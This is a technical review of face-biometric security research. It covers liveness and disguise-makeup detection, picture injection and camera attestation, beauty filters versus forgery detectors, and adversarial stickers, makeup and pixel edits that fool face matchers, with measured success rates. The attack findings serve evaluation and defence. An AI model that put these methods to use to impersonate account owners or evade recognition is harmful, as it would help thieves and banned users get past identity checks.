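Liveness detection can be passive, judging a picture the user has already taken, or active, making the user do something such as blink or turn their head. The US Department of Homeland Security recently tested both kinds. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems missed few enough attacks to meet the test's limit. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the limit. One of those three caught every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users.

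Passive systems refuse many more genuine users in poor light. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to refuse 1% of genuine users. Seven of the nine refused fewer than 3% on every phone in office light, four did when volunteers took the picture through an app without help from staff, and only one did in low light. In low light, one system refused 66% of genuine users on an iPhone 14 but 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

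Neither result says much about makeup, because a made-up stranger is alive.

### Comparing the selfie with the stored picture

Rathgeb and colleagues detected disguises by comparing the new picture with the stored one. Their detector computes an embedding of each picture and subtracts one embedding from the other, number by number. A classifier then classifies the 512 differences as typical of either two pictures of the same person or pictures of a target and an imitator.

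Researchers made 3,290 synthetic imitations to train the classifier because no public collection had enough real ones. For each, they warped a photograph of one person until the eyes, nose and jaw had the target's proportions, as a skilled makeup artist might do with shading. A makeup-transfer network then added the target's makeup.

They tested the detector on MIFS, the collection of made-up celebrity impersonators, and compared it with simpler methods. For a detector, the equal error rate balances missed attacks against genuine attempts wrongly flagged:

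| What the detector used | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the new picture only | 38.8% |
| Skin texture in both pictures | 33.8% |
| Estimated depth of both faces | 21.9% |
| Positions of facial landmarks in both pictures | 16.4% |
| FaceNet embeddings of both pictures | 3.3% |
| ArcFace embeddings of both pictures | 0.7% |

An error rate of 0.7% corresponds to three of the 428 imitations. The commercial matcher in the same study accepted 27 of the imitations at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000. Even if all three misses were among those 27, the detector would have stopped the other 24.

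Some of this success probably comes from ordinary face matching. The classifier learned to separate pairs showing one person from pairs showing two, and nothing in its training required it to recognise makeup. A stricter match threshold also rejects some imitations. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the commercial matcher accepted nine imitations and refused 0.08% of genuine pairs, though the genuine pairs came from a different set of photographs. The detector also hasn't been tested against the seven skilled artists of the later study, who fooled matchers far more often than the people in MIFS did. It would probably miss more of their imitations, since it relies on the same kind of embedding as the matchers they fooled.

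This method needs a trustworthy picture of the person the user claims to be. It can help with a login or a comparison with a photo ID. It can't help a company find a banned user who has returned under a new name, because there is no claimed identity to compare the disguise with.

### Judging a single picture

A detector that needs only the new picture would cover that case too. The poor result in the table (38.8%) doesn't rule out this approach, because that detector was trained only on synthetic attacks and used embeddings meant to change as little as possible when a person's skin changes.

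In *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam (2026) trained networks to detect disguise makeup. They collected 853 pictures of 635 disguised people from the web and from makeup artists' Instagram pages, and 719 pictures of undisguised people. Some of the disguises used latex and silicone.

The detector works in two phases. In the first, a network learns to distinguish disguised faces from undisguised ones using the whole face. Training varies the style of the pictures and penalises features that depend on it, so that the network relies less on a particular camera or lighting. A standard technique then produces a heat map of the parts of the face that most influenced the network's output.

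In the second phase, the software divides the face into seven regions: the forehead, each eye, each cheek, the nose, and the mouth with the chin. A separate small network turns each region into 16 numbers. The software multiplies these by the region's score on the heat map, so a heavily altered nose counts more than an untouched forehead. A final network then makes the decision from all seven sets of numbers.

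On the new pictures, the equal error rate was 9.76%, compared with 15.2% for an earlier detector. Weighting the regions seems to reduce errors. In a preliminary test, the average of the missed-attack and false-alarm rates was 10.4% for the whole-face network alone, 10.0% for the seven regions without weights, and 7.8% with weights. Taraghi and colleagues chose the design by its results on this test, so the 7.8% is probably slightly too low.

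They also tested the detector on SiW-Mv2, an older collection of videos of 14 kinds of attack. The average error was 0% for makeup that impersonates someone, 0% for makeup that hides the wearer's identity, and 1.34% for ordinary cosmetics.

The gap between almost 10% and almost nothing probably comes more from the test sets than from the detector. In the SiW-Mv2 test, the detector had trained on the same kinds of attack, though with different people. The collection also has few makeup videos. *Multi-domain Learning for Updating Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2022), which introduced it, reports 61 videos of impersonation makeup and 22 of makeup that hides the wearer. Even if the test had included all 22 and the detector had made no errors on them, that would show only that the true error rate was probably below about 7%, by the formula that FIDO's laboratories use.

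The detector may also have had clues unrelated to makeup. According to *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019), the researchers who built the forerunner of SiW-Mv2 took the impersonation videos from YouTube at 720p because they had no special makeup artists, and filmed the other makeup themselves at 1080p. If SiW-Mv2 kept this difference, a network could do well by recognising YouTube's compression. The newer pictures are more varied, but their disguised and undisguised faces also came partly from different websites, so the 9.76% could still be too optimistic.

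### Removing the makeup first

Another approach is to remove the makeup by computer and see how much the face changes. Arab, Moghadam and colleagues built such a system in *Revealing True Identity* (2020). A simple classifier first lets through faces with little or no makeup. A generative network then redraws the others without makeup, and the software compares each face before and after. A large difference suggests that the makeup was hiding something.

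The researchers hired a makeup artist to give volunteers false wrinkles, contouring, drawn-on moustaches or thick layers of cosmetics. They photographed the volunteers with an ordinary camera and with one that records short-wave infrared light, in which makeup looks different from skin of any colour. They labelled another 40 pictures of people in ordinary cosmetics as genuine. In the final test, the system missed one of 47 attacks (2.13%) and wrongly flagged three of 127 genuine pictures (2.37%).

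The system was much weaker without infrared. At a very strict setting, Arab and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 0.9685 with infrared and 0.7165 without. These rates equal 123/127 and 91/127, so they must be the shares of genuine faces accepted when none of the attacks got through. A bank that relies on its customers' ordinary selfie cameras would not have infrared, and without it the system refused 28% of genuine faces.

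In principle, an app could also send the cleaned picture to the matcher to identify the wearer. Arab and colleagues measured how closely the cleaned faces resembled the bare ones in structure and texture, but not whether a face recognition network could identify the wearer from them. The network that removes the makeup has to fill in what the makeup covers, and a plausible result may not match the wearer's own skin or eyebrows.

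### One attack in 10,000 sessions

An equal error rate of 0.7%, or even 9.76%, sounds tolerable until one considers how rare attacks are. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack with makeup. The other 9,999 are genuine, and a detector that wrongly flags 9.76% of them raises

9,999 × 0.0976 ≈ 976 false alarms

for every real attack, which it may still miss. At 0.7%, there are about 70. The table adds the makeup-removal system and a looser setting of the detector by Rathgeb and colleagues:

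| Detector | Genuine users flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture (Taraghi and colleagues) | 9.76% | 9.76% | 976 |
| Makeup removal with infrared (Arab and colleagues) | 2.37% | 2.13% | 237 |
| Both pictures (Rathgeb and colleagues) | 0.70% | 0.70% | 70 |
| Both pictures, looser setting | 0.36% | 5% | 36 |

More generally, if *a* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *m* the share of attacks missed and *f* the share of genuine users flagged, the chance that an alarm is real is

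*a*(1 − *m*) / [ *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* ]

Assuming one session in 10,000 is an attack, about 1 in 1,080 alarms from the single-picture detector would be a real attack, compared with 1 in 71 from the detector that uses both pictures. If one session in 100 were an attack, the single-picture detector would raise about ten false alarms per attack, and the two-picture detector fewer than one. Such a detector therefore makes sense where fraud is common or a mistake is expensive, such as in a loan application, and it makes sense to respond to an alarm by asking for other evidence instead of refusing the customer.

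The looser setting is also attractive when attacks are this rare. It misses seven times as many attacks, but the matcher will reject many of those anyway, and it halves the number of customers who are wrongly flagged.

False alarms will affect some people more than others. Ordinary makeup uses the same materials as a disguise, in the same places, and most of the imitations in MIFS were poor enough to score far below a genuine match. A detector can therefore mistake a person in heavy everyday makeup for an unskilled attacker. A detector would have a false alarm rate of 9.76% if it flagged almost everyone in the most heavily made-up tenth of customers and nobody else. Most of those customers would be women, and the detector would flag them again at their next login.

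The two kinds of detector would inconvenience different people. The one that examines a single picture may flag someone who wears the same strong makeup every day each time they log in, even though wearing the same makeup makes matching easier. The one that compares pictures is more likely to flag someone who enrolled with a bare face and wears makeup only for parties.

Other groups are at risk for reasons unrelated to makeup. Taraghi and colleagues found that blur, bad light and compression caused mistakes, which puts people with cheap phones at risk. Arab and colleagues noted that their data had too few examples of some ethnic groups, and that the people in their false alarms belonged to these groups.

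Researchers choose whether to treat cosmetics as suspicious when they label the data. Rathgeb and colleagues insist that makeup alone must not count as an attack, but the SiW-Mv2 dataset counts it as one. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) lists "cosmetic makeup" among the dataset's 14 attack types, separately from impersonation and obfuscation makeup. Flagging cosmetics therefore lowers a detector's error on this class, which Taraghi and colleagues report as 1.34% for theirs. When set to flag only 1% of undisguised faces, their detector flagged about 92% of the cosmetics videos. An app that used the detector as trained on SiW-Mv2 could turn away most customers who wore makeup of that kind.

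### Did the picture come from the camera?

An injected picture doesn't come from the phone's camera, so the most direct defence is to verify its source. With attestation, protected hardware in the phone signs a message confirming that the operating system and the app are unmodified, and the company's server checks the signature. Camera attestation also covers the picture, so any later change invalidates the signature. Face ID does something similar with its infrared captures. Companies that receive selfies from other makers' phones have had fewer ways to verify a picture's source. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) reported that operating systems at the time could not verify that a picture came from the real camera.

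A valid signature shows where a picture came from but not what was in front of the camera. A picture of a stranger made up to look like the owner would still get a valid signature, and so would a photograph of a screen.

Without attestation, companies have to look for indirect signs. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, trained software to tell real cameras from programs that imitate one, using the way the camera behaves during a session in a web browser. They had 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The results depend heavily on how many attacks the company is prepared to miss:

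| Attacks missed | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the detector as highly accurate and report that training on more data noticeably improved it. It does rank most attacks as more suspicious than most genuine sessions, but if one session in 10,000 were an attack, even the loosest of these settings would raise about 1,460 false alarms per attack. The mix of devices could also make the detector look better than it is. About three quarters of the genuine sessions came from Android phones, compared with 38% of the attacks, so it may partly have learned which devices attackers used.

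A phone's motion sensors provide another sign, since a hand is never quite still. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded 375 selfies by 30 people on one model of phone. They also tested 35 stand-ins for attacks: a phone lying on a table or fixed to a mount, a phone held in front of another screen, and genuine recordings with the timing shifted. One method refused no genuine users and missed 44% of the stand-ins. Another refused 2.4% and missed 32%. Both caught every stationary phone, but they might also refuse a customer who props up the phone because they can't hold it steady. The test included no real injections, and Rantahalvari and colleagues point out that an attacker who replaces the picture on a real phone can leave the genuine motion data in place.

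*Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication* (2025) uses the customer's camera as a second authentication factor. Every sensor has tiny, permanent differences in sensitivity between pixels, which leave a faint pattern in its pictures. In the paper's demonstration, a deepfake made from a photograph passed a liveness check but lacked the camera's pattern. A customer with a new phone would have to enrol it first, and an edit to only part of a genuine selfie might leave enough of the pattern to pass.

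### Outside tests of injection defences

The test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics has twice evaluated a commercial product from iProov. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reported in November 2025 that the product had passed at the "High" level of CEN's specification. SecurityBrief US reported that in a later test, Ingenium tried more complex attacks over 40 days and found no way to inject a picture successfully, while the product refused 1.3% of genuine users. The laboratory is independent, but both articles draw on the company's announcements, and companies have little reason to announce a failure.

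*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) reported the discovery of tools for passing off false images as a phone's live camera feed. In November, security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo presented eight months of work on eight Android banking and finance apps and five ready-made face-check kits that developers build into apps. They bypassed every app and kit in at least one way, according to *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026). Laskov doesn't name the products or give success rates, so the result shows that weaknesses are common but doesn't show how often an attack would work.

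The usual answer is to combine defences. The Biometrics Institute (2026), an industry association, recommends supplementing liveness detection with checks of the capture process and signals other than the picture. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues likewise suggest running their detector at a loose setting and relying on later checks to catch the attacks it misses.

Combining checks works well in theory as long as each one rarely refuses genuine users. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks and refuse 2% of genuine users, and their errors are independent. Then 0.1% of attacks get past all three, and 5.9% of genuine users fail at least one. If each check refused 14.6% of genuine users, as virtual camera detection did, the three together would refuse 38%. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker will pick a method that several checks miss, and bad light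 can cause errors in several checks at once.

### Why an edited picture may still show the right person

Forged-media detectors look for traces of manipulation in the picture itself, but harmless edits such as beauty filters leave traces too.

Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Beauty*, measured this with a filter that smooths the skin. They trained two networks to detect face swaps in videos of celebrities, and the same two designs to detect morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture that may match both. They then smoothed the test pictures without changing the detectors' settings. The ranges in the table run from the mildest smoothing to the strongest:

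| Detector | Genuine faces flagged: original | Genuine faces flagged: smoothed | Forgeries missed: original | Forgeries missed: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swaps, AlexNet | 22% | 30–57% | 22% | 8–14% |
| Face swaps, VGG19 | 30% | 23–25% | 30% | 43–48% |
| Morphs, AlexNet | 25% | 70–80% | 30% | 7–12% |
| Morphs, VGG19 | 18% | 90–100% | 20% | 0% |

Both networks are old designs and made many errors even on the original pictures, so current products should do better. The false alarm rates for smoothed faces in the morph test are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the test used few genuine pictures. The effect of smoothing is still clear. After smoothing, the second morph detector caught every morph, but from the second-mildest level up it also flagged every genuine face, so it was in effect detecting smooth skin. On smoothed face swaps, the same type of network instead missed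 almost half of the forgeries, so an attacker might use a beauty filter to hide the traces of a swap.

Concas and colleagues call the false alarms in the morph test "expected and desirable", because a filter is a manipulation. That is reasonable if the detector is meant to find edited pictures, for instance among passport photographs, where nobody should be using a filter. At a login, however, the company wants to know who the person is. A detector that correctly identified edits would flag a filtered selfie of the owner and pass an unedited picture of a lookalike, which is the wrong result in both cases.

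Such a flag can still be useful if the app asks for another picture with the filter off and lets the matcher decide on that one. This works for a selfie taken on the spot, but not for a filtered profile photo the company has already stored. It also doesn't help if a phone smooths every selfie automatically, because its owner could be flagged on every attempt.

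## How far laboratory results apply to deployed apps

A bank or phone maker cannot directly infer from published success rates how often an attack on its own product would work. Most researchers use a looser match threshold than a product would, and they edit image files instead of real faces. They often have full access to the network under attack, and some of their edits change a face so much that people no longer recognise it.

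### Stricter thresholds

Most success rates for computed edits are based on a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100. NIST requires 1 in 10,000 for logins, and Apple claims less than 1 in a million for Face ID. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, and a bell curve gives a rough estimate of how much.

If the scores of edited pictures against the target vary as much as the scores between strangers do, an attack's success rate at one threshold can be used to estimate its rate at a stricter one. At an FMR of 1 in 100, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the strangers' average. 3DAM-GAN, the attack that copies makeup from another picture, succeeded 67% of the time at this setting, so its average score should be 0.44 standard deviations above the threshold, or 2.77 above the strangers' average. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to 3.09, and 37%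 of the pictures should still pass, close to the 36% that Lyu and colleagues measured.

The same calculation gives 24% for AMT-GAN, which is also what they measured. For the skilled makeup artists, who succeeded 89% of the time at 1 in 100, it predicts 43% at 1 in 10,000 and 24% at 1 in 100,000. The measured rates were 54% and 20%. The method is therefore good enough for a rough forecast at stricter settings:

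| Attack | FMR of 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-TGD | 86% | 38% | 9% |
| 3DAM-GAN | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| CLIP2Protect | 65% | 16% | 2% |
| AMT-GAN | 52% | 9% | 1% |

Even a 1% chance of matching is far higher than a random stranger's one in a million. But the forecasts for the three makeup attacks are probably too high, because more than 4% of unedited faces matched the target at the nominal FMR of 1 in 100. The forecasts also apply only to finished pictures, and an attacker with a good surrogate model can keep searching until a picture passes a stricter threshold, as Qiu and colleagues did with SemanticAdv.

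A stricter threshold makes dodging easier. With a BoundStyle budget of 2, the networks accepted 74% of the edited pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild at an FMR of 1 in 100. At 1 in 10,000, the calculation gives about 23%. The true figure is probably higher, because same-person scores tend to vary more than scores between strangers. For the skilled artists, the calculation gives a recognition rate of 3% at 1 in 10,000, but the matcher's actual rate was 10.5%. A test at 1 in 100 therefore tends to exaggerate the danger to an account and understate how easily a banned user could avoid a match.

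### Does the face still look like the same person?

A matcher is clearly wrong to reject an edited face only if people would still recognise the person, and the 181 volunteers in the survey by Shapira and colleagues often failed to do so. The survey included both DiffPrivate and BoundStyle edits. Each volunteer saw 30 random pairs of photographs, 20 of the same person and ten of different people.

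The table compares the volunteers' answers with the average for the seven undefended networks, weighted by the number of pairs from each photo collection. For edited pairs, the correct answer was always "same person".

| Edit to one photograph | People who answered correctly | Pairs the networks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | 99% |
| BoundStyle, budget 1 | 65% | 88% |
| BoundStyle, budget 1.5 | 57% | 80% |
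| BoundStyle, budget 2 | 48% | 68% |
| BoundStyle, budget 3 | 33% | 42% |
| DiffPrivate, budget 2 | 70% | 85% |
| DiffPrivate, budget 3 | 67% | 76% |
| DiffPrivate, budget 4 | 55% | 56% |
| DiffPrivate, budget 5 | 55% | 34% |
| DiffPrivate, budget 6 | 47% | 27% |

At a budget of 2 for BoundStyle, the networks rejected 32% of pairs and people rejected 52%. The pairs that the networks rejected could all be among those that people rejected, so the BoundStyle averages do not prove that the networks made any clear mistakes.

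The two largest DiffPrivate budgets are different. At a budget of 6, people accepted 47% of the pairs and the networks rejected 73%. These shares add up to 120%, so in roughly a fifth of cases or more, a network rejected a pair that people accepted. This fits the other evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on noise people cannot see.

The comparison is rough, because each volunteer saw only a sample of the pairs and the networks used a loose threshold. At a phone's stricter threshold, the networks would reject more of the BoundStyle pictures, perhaps including many that people accept.

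Shapira and colleagues describe their largest budgets as stress tests, not realistic attacks. A rule allowing only edits that leave people's accuracy unchanged would exclude even the smallest BoundStyle budget. Any fixed budget also sets the same limit for every face, although the same change to the latent code may barely alter one face and transform another.

A fairer test would show people each edited picture and count a rejection as the matcher's mistake only if most of them still recognised the person. For impersonation, it would also ask them to compare the picture with the target. If they agree that it looks like the target, the matcher has made the same mistake they did.

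Whether a network appears safe can depend on how much the test allows a face to change. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023) set a limit on facial changes by eye, then varied it. ArcFace recognised 98% of the edited faces at a quarter of the original limit, 85% at the limit and 4% at eight times the limit. A search without a limit found edits that fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but these edits were on average two to three times larger than the original limit.

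A thief has no reason to stay within these limits. If an app accepts an injected picture that looks exactly like the account's owner, the thief gets in because the liveness and camera checks failed, even though the matcher worked correctly.

### From an image file to a real face

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, measured how much less effective an attack is on a real face in front of a camera than in digital images. Their method, FaceAdv, designs three small stickers for the attacker's face. While designing them, it places them on a 3D model of the face and varies the distance, lighting and angle, so that the printed stickers should still work when the attacker moves.

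The table shows how often the stickers succeeded when the researchers added them to image files and when volunteers wore them in front of an ordinary webcam. CosFace is a network similar to ArcFace.

| Test | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, image files | 63% | 89% | 95% |
| Impersonation, webcam | 4% | 29% | 54% |
| Dodging, image files | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Dodging, webcam | 75% | 100% | 100% |

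The average success rate for impersonation fell from 82% with image files to 29% in front of the webcam. That is a drop of 53 percentage points, or almost two thirds, though Shen and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 50%. The success rate for dodging barely changed. An earlier method that used printed glasses was even worse at impersonation, succeeding with 15% to 71% of the image files but never in front of the webcam.

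ArcFace was hard to fool from the front, but the impersonation rate rose from 4% to 29% when the volunteers turned their heads by 20 degrees, so that the side with most of the stickers faced the camera. An app that requires the user to look straight at the camera would make this attack harder.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Shen and colleagues describe ten volunteers and about 110 video frames for each, but nearly all the webcam results are multiples of one eighth for dodging and one twenty-fourth for impersonation, which suggests eight attackers with three targets each. If so, 4% is one success in 24. The attackers also had full access to the networks, which classified each face as one of only 153 known people and used no match threshold.

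Printing causes part of the loss. In *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022) printed altered portraits and photographed the prints from different angles and in different lighting. Noise too faint to see made their attack more successful on image files but stopped helping once they printed the pictures. Smoother patterns survive printing better. BoundStyle's changes contain little fine detail, so printing should weaken them less than DiffPrivate's, though this is an inference.

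Singh and colleagues considered a fraud in which someone registers with an altered photograph so that a different person can later pass the check. This is a risk for apps that compare selfies with printed identity documents.

Newer physical attacks are easier to prepare, but the main results still concern dodging, which means avoiding recognition. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that can be designed without knowing the network's internal settings. The patch kept that network from recognising the wearer and also worked against a second one. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), the attacker displays the pattern on a phone screen instead of printing it. In a live demonstration, this stopped a deployed face recognition camera from recognising authorised users.

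### Infrared and depth

All these tests used ordinary images. Face ID also uses an infrared picture and a depth map, which should respond differently to makeup and filters. The following table is an inference from how such sensors work, not a set of measurements:

| Change | Colour picture | Infrared picture | Depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered selfie on a screen | Shows the edited face | Probably shows no usable face | Flat |
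| Lipstick or eye shadow | Changes clearly | Depends on the pigment | Almost unchanged |
| Shading that makes the nose look narrower | Nose looks narrower | Depends on the pigment | Shows the real nose |
| Latex or silicone on the face | Changes | Changes | Changes |

A beauty filter should have almost no bearing on unlocking a phone that measures depth, because the phone takes its own pictures and a filtered photo shown on a screen is flat. Impersonation with makeup should also be harder. Shading can imitate someone's cheekbones in a photograph, but the depth map would still show the wearer's real cheekbones.

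It is less clear how far the results on dodging apply. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report volunteers who could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing computed face paint, which suggests that paint can disrupt an infrared system too. Arab and colleagues found makeup easier to see in short-wave infrared, but phones normally use shorter infrared wavelengths, at which the same pigments may look different.

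A direct test would photograph the same people with and without makeup using all three kinds of sensor, and report how much each contributes to the change in score. It should also include objects that alter the face's shape. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that AT3D, an attack using a 3D-printed object worn on the face, can evade both face matchers and liveness checks.

Infrared sensors may also create new weaknesses. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier attack that shone infrared light onto the face, and point out that the infrared filters in ordinary cameras easily block that light. A phone that relies on infrared has to let at least some of it through.

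### What the attacker knows

The attacker's knowledge can matter more than the kind of edit. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, gave simulated attackers different amounts of information about a network that had to recognise 100 people. The table shows how often dodging succeeded:

| Network and attack | No knowledge | Training photographs only | Network design only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
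| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| FaceNet, pixel noise | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest ArcFace network, stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| Largest ArcFace network, pixel noise | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

A white-box result can be almost meaningless for a closed product, as with the stickers on ArcFace, or fairly close to what an outsider could achieve, as with pixel noise. The tests also used image files, with the stickers drawn on by computer, so real stickers would probably work less well.

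Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a network's design helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. But they appear to have built the attacker's copy and the real system from the same pretrained network. If so, an attacker who knew the design also knew many of the internal settings, which would exaggerate the benefit of knowing the design. The result still suggests a risk for companies that adapt a freely available network, because an attacker can download the same one.

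In one-to-one comparisons at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, attackers with no knowledge of the system succeeded more often with accessories. Stickers fooled FaceNet 13% of the time instead of 1%, and glasses 54% instead of 13%. Tong and colleagues conclude that one-to-one systems are more vulnerable to nearly all the attacks, but pixel noise succeeded less often, at 55% instead of 83%.

Small samples also add uncertainty. Tong and colleagues used 100 test photographs, and Shapira and colleagues used 372 pairs because computing the edits took so long. For the 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to show a large effect on dodging, but not to show that impersonation is rare. Even if an attack failed on all 372 pairs, the formula that FIDO's laboratories use would show only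 that its true success rate was probably below 1 in 230.

Tests on commercial products, such as those of Face++ and AliYun in 2019, avoid the problem of access but soon become outdated.

### Attempts at a common test

Results are hard to compare when every study uses its own threshold, limit and photographs. Tong and colleagues proposed that testers always specify the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge, the goal, and whether each face gets its own design. The last choice can matter a lot. Stickers designed for one face fooled the largest ArcFace network 93% of the time. When 20 faces shared a design, stickers never worked, but patterned face masks still succeeded 67% of the time.

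Pérez and colleagues tested whether a face with edited visible features is still closer to its original than to anyone else in a large collection. Accuracy depended on the size of the collection, falling from about 85% with 5,000 people to about 70% with a million. All three networks they tested were disproportionately sensitive to glasses, while changes to the smile or gender had the least effect. However, the faces were all computer-generated, and the test searches a collection instead of making the one-to-one comparison used at a login.

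For closed products, a fixed set of pictures is more practical. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents one called RobFace. It contains 26,336 samples covering eight kinds of change, including age, pose, lighting, glasses and two kinds of pixel noise. A tester only has to run the pictures through the system and count how often it is right.

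To build RobFace, Zhang and Sun generated many edited faces for each kind of change. They then chose a small subset on which five networks' results best matched those from full attacks on the same networks. Across nine networks, including four not used to choose the subset, the correlation between RobFace results and full attack results was between 0.90 and 0.99. RobFace was also more than 200 times faster than the full attacks.

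A high correlation means that RobFace ranks networks in nearly the right order, but its success rates can still be wrong. For lighting, the correlation was 0.99 even though the rates differed noticeably. Four new networks are too few to show that the ranking would hold for commercial products. Developers could train a network on the published pictures to improve its score, so Zhang and Sun let testers use a secret number to generate a different selection.

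*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which teams defended matchers against attacks computed on a surrogate ArcFace network. The final test had 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts, far more than most studies use. The winning team used FaceNet and blurred each picture slightly, but the attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time.

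Tremoço and colleagues conclude that impersonation was consistently harder than dodging. The two methods used for both goals fit that conclusion against three of the four entries. Against the winner, one method succeeded 41% of the time at dodging and 20% at impersonation, while the other succeeded 14% of the time at dodging and 6% at impersonation. Against the fourth entry, impersonation was easier, but that entry had an equal error rate of 39% even without an attack, so it could barely recognise anyone. The winner's equal error rate without an attack was 4.1%, which is also poor for a modern matcher, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products.

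The attacks in the final test were pixel noise, corrupted colour values and a grid of black lines. None of these four tests includes makeup or beauty filters, so a good result on all of them would not show how a product responds to either.

### Does an attack need to look natural?

Researchers often try to make their attacks hard for people to notice. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, argue that cost and ease matter more in practice, because many face checks happen with nobody watching. As an example, they shone coloured light on printed photographs of the people they wanted to impersonate. In the best conditions, a research liveness detector accepted 96% of the photographs, compared with 7% without the light, and 88% passed the entire face check.

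They also surveyed 40 people who worked in the industry, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. 78% considered attacks without a noise limit more harmful than pixel noise, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. Respondents generally rated the most visible attacks the most harmful, and all named cheap equipment as a main factor in how serious a threat is.

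The survey is weak evidence of the actual risk. Respondents saw how well each attack had performed in published tests, but the coloured-light attack did much worse outside the laboratory, succeeding only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time on two companies' liveness products. Some of the survey's percentages, such as 96% and 24%, are also impossible with 40 respondents, although they would fit 50. The attacks without a noise limit included subtle changes of colour and style as well as obvious patches, so the 78% is not evidence that respondents feared obvious attacks more than natural-looking ones.

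The first commercial product would exceed FIDO's limit, which allows a selfie check to accept each kind of attack object at most 7% of the time. Cao and colleagues chose the colours at random for this test, so an attacker who fitted them to the product might succeed more often. But they found that the pictures often failed the products' other requirements, such as showing the area around the face.

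How natural an edit must look depends on who will see it. A profile photo, a passport picture or a selfie that goes to a human reviewer has to look plausible to people. A thief alone with a stolen phone has nobody watching, and may find it easier to hold up a photograph of the owner than to imitate the owner with makeup.
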